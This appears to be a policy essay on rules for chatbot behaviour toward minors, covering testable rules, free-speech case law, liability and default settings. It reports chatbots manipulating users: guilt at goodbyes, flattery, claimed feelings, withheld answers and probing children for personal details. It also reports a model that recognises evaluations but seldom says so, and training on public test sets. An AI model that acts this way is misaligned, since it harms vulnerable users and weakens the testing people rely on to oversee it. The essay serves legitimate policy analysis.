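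Huang and colleagues found that their main judge, Claude Opus 4.6, agreed with human readers 97.5% of the time on invented personal details but only 70% of the time on flattery. Two people reading the same replies agreed with each other about flattery 90% of the time, so people can evidently recognize it better than the judge can. These figures are rough because they rest on 20 replies per behavior. The ranking of models hardly changed when judges from two other companies scored the replies, which suggests that automated judges are more reliable for comparing chatbots than for deciding whether one has passed.

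The SAFE-Teen clinicians disagreed with each other fairly often, particularly about whether a criterion applied. A better judge cannot fix that, because the experts have not agreed on the right answer.

A model may also behave better when it recognizes a test. According to IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but said so in only 2.3% of interactions. Test messages taken from real users should be harder to recognize as tests. A sample of real conversations, with names removed, would be better still, but only the company has those.

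Companies can also train a model on a public test. Huang and colleagues published their opening messages in May 2026, and the four newest models they tested came out that September. To check for this, they kept a second set of 229 longer conversations private. Grok 4.7 and GPT-6 Astra had the lowest failure rates on both sets, so their progress does not seem to come only from training on the public messages. A regulator would also need a private set and would need to replace it from time to time.

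It would also have to repeat the whole test after each update and check each behavior separately. Claude Opus 5.5 broke slightly fewer of the requirements overall than Opus 4.7, but it failed to disclose that it was an AI 16 percentage points more often. OpenAI similarly acknowledges in *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026) that problems with tone and conversational flow "don't always show up in benchmarks".

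### Which behaviors could become rules?

A rule is precise enough to be checked if two careful people reading the same conversation would usually agree on whether the chatbot broke it. The table applies that test to the behaviors above. The wording of the rules is only a suggestion, and the agreement figures come from tests of similar but not identical definitions.

| Behavior | A rule that an inspector could apply | Agreement between two readers | What would still be disputed |
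|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure at a goodbye | After a goodbye, ask nothing, express no hurt and hint at nothing more to come | Nearly complete | Whether the user really said goodbye |
| Claims to have a body or a past | Never make them outside role-play | 95% | What counts as role-play |
| Claims of feeling | Never claim to love, miss or need the user | 85% | Polite phrases such as "I'm glad you told me" |
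| Prompts to continue | Never withhold part of an answer to keep the user talking | 95% | Which follow-up questions are useful |
| Requests for personal details | Never ask a child for her full name, address, school or photograph unless the task needs it | Not measured | What the task needs |
| Flattery | Praise only in proportion to the work | 90% | How good the work is |

The rule on goodbyes is the strongest candidate because the user's own words trigger it, only the next reply matters, and it covers attempts to keep the user talking through curiosity as well as guilt. It needs an exception for users in immediate danger, to whom a chatbot should not simply say goodbye. It also protects only users who say goodbye, although they tend to be the ones in long conversations.

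Claims to be human or to have a human life are nearly as easy to check. In June 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) released a benchmark that tests whether AI systems disclose that they are AI when asked, in five languages and in both text and speech. Current models could improve. Even Grok 4.7 failed 53% of Huang and colleagues' checks on disclosure, though many of those checks involve a user who treats the chatbot as a person without asking whether it is one.

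The rule on personal details comes closest to the Code's own standard but has the least evidence behind it. *CAREBench* (2026), a child safety benchmark, covers drawing identifying information out of people in conversation, but groups it with compiling dossiers on minors, which is quite different from a chatbot asking a girl in a friendly tone which school she goes to. The rule should apply only to questions about identifying details, because the SAFE-Teen clinicians want a chatbot to ask a distressed teenager whether she is safe.

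Prompts to continue are harder to define and test. "Shall I test you on this?" is useful to a girl revising chemistry, but if she has already finished, it serves to keep her chatting. The readers agreed well on the replies they saw, but the verdict changed in 39% of the comparisons when the researchers reworded the user's message, more than for any other behavior. An inspector could reliably ban only the crude version, in which the chatbot holds something back.

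A rule against flattery probably cannot apply to single replies, since an inspector would have to know how good an essay was to judge whether the praise was deserved. She could instead give the chatbot a strong essay and a weak one, each many times in separate conversations, and see whether the praise differed. If the chatbot also called the weak essay "the best I've read all week", she could recognize the flattery without much skill at judging essays.

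## What stands in the way of a design code for model behavior?

An inspector can test whether a chatbot pesters a girl after she says goodbye. It is harder to decide whether a government may forbid this and whom it should punish. Critics object that a model's behavior is speech, that no law can define good behavior clearly enough, that too many people share control of a chatbot for any one of them to be held responsible, and that rules made for children should not apply to adults.

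### Is a chatbot's output speech?

A platform can make a child's profile private without changing what she posts, but a chatbot's manner is harder to separate from its words. A law that stops a chatbot from telling a 15-year-old that it misses her bans a particular statement, and the First Amendment makes that hard for American governments to do.

The best-known case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, followed the suicide of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old who had spent months in intimate, sexualized conversations with a character on Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google. The company argued that the First Amendment barred all her claims because its users had a right to receive the chatbot's output, much as people have a right to read novels and play video games.

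In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway agreed that the company could assert its users' rights, but she was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech" so early in the case. The company had compared chatbots to video games and social media without explaining what made a language model's words expressive. Conway relied on an opinion in which Supreme Court Justice Barrett asked whether a company still makes an expressive choice when it leaves the decision to an AI.

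Conway also let Garcia sue under product liability law, which makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective goods. Courts don't usually treat words or ideas as products, so Conway treated Character.AI as a product only where Garcia objected to its design, not to the ideas expressed in it. The design objections included the lack of age checks, the lack of any way to screen out indecent content, and the characters' human mannerisms. The mannerisms are hard to separate from the ideas expressed, because they consist mostly of what the chatbot writes.

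The ruling carries little weight as a precedent because no higher court reviewed Conway's reasoning. Rinkerman (2026), in *New Trends in Potential Liabilities of Generative AI Developers and Providers*, notes that she refused to clear the way for an early appeal and that the parties announced a settlement on 7 January 2026.

Courts had still given no definitive guidance on the matter by July 2026, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Does AI have speech rights?* A California court is coordinating twelve cases. According to the National Law Review, the plaintiffs blame ChatGPT's "sycophantic design", among other things, for psychological harm. In Florida, a widow alleges that ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the university shooting that killed her husband. OpenAI has raised a First Amendment defense there too, and she is contesting it, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't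 Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

Judges have seemed more comfortable with cases over false statements. In July 2026, Google was ordered to defend a defamation suit over what its AI had said about an activist (Claims Journal, *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit*, 2026). A Munich court went further, holding that the AI summaries above Google's search results are Google's own content and temporarily barring the company from repeating false claims about two publishers, according to a post in Techdirt's *liability* archive.

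An American company faces a legal disadvantage whether or not its chatbot's words count as speech. If they are the company's own speech, they get constitutional protection, but the company has to answer for falsehoods roughly as a newspaper would. If they are not speech, the company loses the free speech defense and product liability law can apply more broadly.

Dobson Santiago (2026), in *The Listener's First Amendment*, argues that courts are asking about the wrong party, because readers have rights of their own regardless of who or what wrote the text. His best authority is *Lamont v. Postmaster General*, a 1965 case in which the Supreme Court struck down a law that made people ask the post office to deliver "communist political propaganda" from abroad. The Americans who wanted the pamphlets won even though the senders were foreign governments with doubtful rights under the American constitution.

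This reasoning is persuasive, and it weakens the main argument on the other side. Columbia Journalism Review cites a 2021 paper by Bender, Gebru and colleagues, which describes language models as stitching words together without reference to meaning. Even if that were true of current models, a girl who reads a chatbot's explanation of photosynthesis would still learn something from it. *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?* (Lyons, 2026) also concludes that many outputs are protected. Anyone drafting a design code for models should probably assume that American courts will eventually agree, at least about ordinary answers.

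### Rules on settings, manner and subject

Even if the First Amendment protected a chatbot's words, Dobson Santiago would leave its "functional or operational design" unprotected. He admits that the distinction between words and design is hardest to apply where it matters most. A lawnmower without a blade guard has a defect that has nothing to do with speech, but if a company builds a chatbot to hold a lonely teenager's attention with intimate, manipulative language, the defect is in what the chatbot tells the teenager.

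So a rule's risk in court depends on what an official has to look at to apply it. The table orders some possible rules from safest to riskiest. The last column is a forecast, since no appeals court has ruled on any of these rules.

| Rule for a chatbot | What the official looks at | Likely free speech problem |
|---|---|---|
| Memory and notifications off by default | A switch | Small |
| A daily time limit | A clock | Moderate, since it limits how much a user can read on any subject |
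| Admitting to being an AI when asked | One factual answer | Moderate, since it compels speech, though only a plain fact |
| No guilt when the user says goodbye | The words, whatever the subject | Serious |
| No flattery | The words, and how good the user's work was | Serious |
| No discussion of a lawful subject | The subject | Severe |

Even the defaults in the top row are not entirely safe from legal challenge. California's rule on like counts also worked through a setting, and the Ninth Circuit still treated it as a restriction on content. But a default that deletes yesterday's conversation from a model's memory has the same effect whatever the conversation was about.

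The best defense of rules on how a chatbot speaks is that they leave every idea available. A chatbot that may not beg a child to keep chatting can still discuss love, loneliness or reasons to stay up late. A court might accept this defense, particularly if the rule covers only a few well-defined tactics, but it might instead treat begging as a message like any other. The age of the audience would give the state only limited help, because in 2011 the Supreme Court struck down California's restrictions on selling violent video games to minors.

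Lawsuits after the fact are another route. *The Ninth Circuit Provides a Potential Roadmap for Future Child Safety Laws* (Johnson, 2026) reports that a California jury found Meta and YouTube liable in March 2026 for negligently designing addictive features. But the verdict concerned social media features, and a chatbot company would have a better free speech defense. AEI's *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues* argues that if the First Amendment protects chatbot speech, it would probably defeat most injury claims short of incitement to violence.

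These obstacles are mostly American. British judges weigh freedom of expression against children's other rights, as the Upper Tribunal did with TikTok, so a British rule against guilt-tripping children would be much easier to defend in court.

### The best interests of two million teenagers

The Ninth Circuit found "best interests of children" too vague as a test for companies that handle children's data, and the phrase is even harder to define for a chatbot.

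The "best interests" standard does not specify whether a chatbot's advice must be good for each child or only for children on average. Suppose two million teenagers tell a chatbot that they have quarrelled with a parent, and it encourages each of them to talk it over with that parent. This is good advice for most of them, but if one in a thousand has a parent who hits them, it is dangerous for 2,000 children. The company would be liable to all 2,000 if the law applied the standard to each child, but would have done nothing wrong if the law applied it to children on average.

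A chatbot has an advantage over an app setting because it can ask a question first. If it asks a girl whether she feels safe at home, it can adapt its advice to her situation, somewhat as a family judge would. But it has only the child's account, and she may not want to say what happened. The company also still has to train the model before knowing which answers a regulator will punish.

Supporters of these laws reply that better drafting can solve the problem. EPIC's *Ninth Circuit Deals Another Blow to Big Tech's Campaign for Broad Immunity* stresses that the judges faulted only certain terms. Johnson, who filed a brief supporting California's law for the charity Common Sense Media, advises legislators to define "best interests" or avoid it, and to regulate particular features. (The UN has explained what the phrase means online, she notes, but the United States never ratified the convention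 it comes from.)

Washington State's 2026 law on companion chatbots, HB 2225, requires companies to take reasonable measures against "manipulative engagement techniques" that draw a minor into an emotional relationship with a chatbot or prolong one. Fisher Phillips' *Controlling Companion Chatbots* (2026) lists some of them, including excessive praise, mimicking a romantic partner, and prompting a minor to come back for emotional support.

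This is far clearer than "best interests", but the list is non-exhaustive, so a company could avoid everything on it and still break the law, as Mondaq's *Washington's New AI Companion Chatbot Law* points out. While the bill was pending, Reason Foundation's *Washington's companion chatbot bill leaves important details open-ended* (2026) asked for "clearly defined, testable, and objective requirements" instead. Reason, a free-market think tank, would presumably prefer fewer rules of any kind, but the word "excessive" does leave judges a lot of discretion over how much praise is allowed.

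California's SB 1119 has a closed list of behaviors, which gives companies fairer warning but leaves out other ways a chatbot can keep a child talking. An app developer has to think of a substitute for a banned feature and build it. But if a chatbot developer rewards replies that keep users engaged and penalizes only the listed behaviors, training may produce an unlisted behavior that works just as well, without anyone having planned it. A legislature could let a regulator add to the list, which would at least shorten the delay before new behaviors are covered.

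Making a rule more precise also makes it harder to defend under the First Amendment. "Never tell a child that you miss her" is about as clear as a law can be because it identifies the words that the state forbids. A vaguer ban on "harmful design" seems less like censorship but gives companies much less guidance. The rule on goodbyes proposed in the last section may be close to the best compromise, since it applies only at one moment and doesn't depend on the subject of the conversation.

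### Who answers for a changed default?

Suppose the flirtatious companion app described earlier plays a 15-year-old girl's boyfriend at her request, and the relationship harms her. The developer, the deployer who overrode the model's usual reserve, and the girl all contributed to the result.

The girl's request should count the least. California doesn't let even a parent waive its rules on romance, and a child hasn't really accepted a risk just because she asks for something a law is meant to keep from her.

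The deployer is in the weakest position to deny responsibility, because it wrote the instruction, chose its customers and could have checked their ages. California's first chatbot law, SB 243, puts its duties on "operators", the companies that offer a companion chatbot to users (Feinstein and Floyd, *SB 243*). A developer that runs its own app, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, is also an operator.

It is less clear whether the developer shares the blame, but the *Garcia* case gives some guidance. Under the Florida law that Conway applied, a company that supplies a part is liable if the part was defective and caused the harm. It is also liable if it substantially participated in building the part into the product, and doing so made the product defective and caused the harm. Garcia alleged that Google had originally built the underlying model, contributed technology to the app and supplied computing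 power that the app needed to run. Conway found this enough to let the claim proceed. She also allowed a claim that Google had knowingly helped, based on allegations that its own researchers had warned of the dangers. The case settled, so Garcia never had to prove these allegations.

On that reasoning, the developer in the example has a good defense. Its default was protective, so the part was not defective in this respect, and selling the deployer the same access it sells everyone else is probably not substantial participation. The defense would weaken if the developer's engineers had helped make the character more flirtatious, or if the developer kept supplying the app after learning that children used it.

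The answer depends on the facts. The table extends Conway's reasoning and California's statutes to four situations. No court has decided a case like any of them.

| What happened | Deployer | Developer |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's default was harmful and the deployer left it alone | Probably liable | Probably liable, for a defective part |
| The default was protective and the deployer overrode it | Probably liable | Liable only if it took part or knew |
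| The default was protective and an adult asked for something else | Probably not liable, if the change was lawful | Probably not liable |
| The default was protective and a child talked the model out of it | Liable if it had to treat her as a child and took too little care | Possibly liable, if the model gave way too easily |

The last row is the hardest because everyone can blame someone else. The deployer relied on the developer's training, the developer relied on the deployer to check ages, and the model complied after the girl's seventh request. Companies cannot avoid responsibility by blaming the model. In a 2026 case about hacking law, the Ninth Circuit held that a person, not an AI agent, does the "accessing". Masnick writes in Techdirt's *negligence* archive that the hard part is working out which person.

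Making only the deployer liable would be simple, but a small deployer may have no money. Character.AI, once valued at a billion dollars, is now bankrupt (Dupré, 2026, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*). A family that won a judgment against such a company might collect very little, which is a strong practical reason to make the developer liable too. But a developer that had to pay for every app's mistakes would lock its defaults for everyone, including novelists who want help with a love scene.

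The best reply to the objection is to make each party responsible for what it can change. The developer would be responsible for its defaults and for a minimum set of protections that no deployer can remove, the deployer for its instructions and for knowing who its users are, and adult users for their own lawful requests. This requires records of who changed what, which companies could keep fairly cheaply. It would not settle every case, but courts already divide responsibility this way between car-part makers and carmakers.

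### Models that anyone can download

The scheme works less well when the developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run the model, retrain it to remove its protective defaults and offer the result to the public. The developer can't fix a bad default in copies people have already downloaded, or cut off an abusive app that runs on one.

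Conway said in her ruling that Google would not have supplied a part if Character.AI had merely used similar technology that Google had made public. A developer of downloadable models would certainly cite this, but publishing a method is different from publishing the finished weights, which a deployer can put straight into a product. The weights look much more like a defective part if the harmful behavior was already in them, while a deployer who added it by retraining looks more like the manufacturer.

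Regulators can still reach most children by regulating apps, since few 14-year-olds will set up a model themselves. A company that offers a companion chatbot to the public has the same duties under SB 1119 whether it rents the model or downloads it. No code can govern an anonymous app based abroad or a teenager who runs a model on his own computer. That gap doesn't justify leaving the popular apps unregulated, and the UK Code has never covered everything a child can install either.

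### Should adults get protective defaults too?

Children's codes rest on the idea that children understand risks less well than adults, and on laws that protect them for that reason, neither of which applies to a healthy adult. Legislators have therefore extended the mildest rules to adults and kept most of the others for children. SB 243's notice that a chatbot is artificial covers users of any age, as ZwillGen explains. Washington's law requires reminders that a chatbot is artificial every three hours for adults and every hour for minors, according to Hunton's *Washington State Enacts Law Regulating AI Companion Chatbots*, but its rules on manipulation protect only minors.

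The case for going further comes from the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who call their position "libertarian paternalism". In *Nudge* (2008) they argue that somebody always has to choose a starting point, so it may as well be the one that leaves people better off by their own standards. People who disagree should be able to change it easily. This argument suits chatbots well because a model always has some tendency to flatter or not to flatter, whereas a cafeteria could at least arrange its food at random. Under a protective default, an adult would get honest comments on his business plan but could ask for praise instead.

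The philosophers Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch argued in 2010 that a nudge that works through people's inattention bypasses their judgment, even if they remain free to choose. The economist Edward Glaeser pointed out in 2006 that officials make mistakes too, and that voters find it harder to notice a soft measure than a ban or a tax. The economist Robert Sugden doubts that people have a stable set of "true" preferences for a planner to discover.

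Sugden's doubt applies strongly to chatbots. Users gave the flattering version of GPT-4o good ratings, so by one measure they preferred it. Many of them might have preferred frank answers if asked on a calmer day. Whoever sets the default, whether a regulator or OpenAI, has to decide which of these preferences to respect. Leaving adults alone is not an option, because someone must choose a default. This does not show that the state should choose it, but without a rule a company will, and it may gain from a poor choice.

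### Whose views would the default carry?

A general-purpose assistant answers questions about immigration, religion and war, so its defaults may influence what people think. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch et al., 2023) describes an experiment in which 1,506 people wrote about whether social media is good for society, some of them with a writing assistant that favored one side. The assistant shifted both the opinions people expressed in their text and those they reported in a survey afterwards. The effect was small and the subject fairly mild, but a national default would operate on every subject for years.

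*AI and the First Amendment* (Barthold, 2026) argues for treating AI output as speech, mainly because the alternative is a government that decides what AI may tell people. Bloomberg Law's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* quotes one commentator, Branum, who imagines a government requiring chatbots to recognize only two genders. People who would welcome that rule can easily imagine the next government requiring the opposite.

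In April 2026, Elon Musk's company xAI sued Colorado over a law against discrimination by AI systems in employment and other decisions. xAI said the law would make developers "embed the state's preferred views into the very fabric of AI systems", according to Bloomberg Law's *Elon Musk's xAI Sues Colorado Over AI Anti-Discrimination Law* (2026). The US Justice Department took xAI's side, as Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* reports. Colorado's legislators meanwhile advanced a narrower version that relied more on disclosure, according to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*. A rule on chatbot notifications would be much harder to describe as a political view than a law on discrimination in decisions such as hiring.

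For adults, the state could set the defaults that work the same way whatever the user believes, such as those for memory, notifications and pressure to stay when a user says goodbye, and leave the rest to competing companies. Only some rules against flattery would meet this test. A rule against calling every essay brilliant would, because it applies equally to socialist and conservative essays. A rule against agreeing with users who are wrong is harmless when the mistake is in long division, but applying it to a claim about an election requires an official to decide who is right.

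Letting adults change the default would not remove every legal risk. The law in *Lamont* also let people change the default, since anyone could get the pamphlets by asking for them. The Supreme Court still struck it down because having to ask the government for disfavored reading was likely to deter people. Adults who change a chatbot's settings deal with a company instead of the government, which is a real difference. But SB 1119 may require them to establish their age first, and they may mind that much more when they want a romantic role-play than when they want the chatbot to remember a shopping list.
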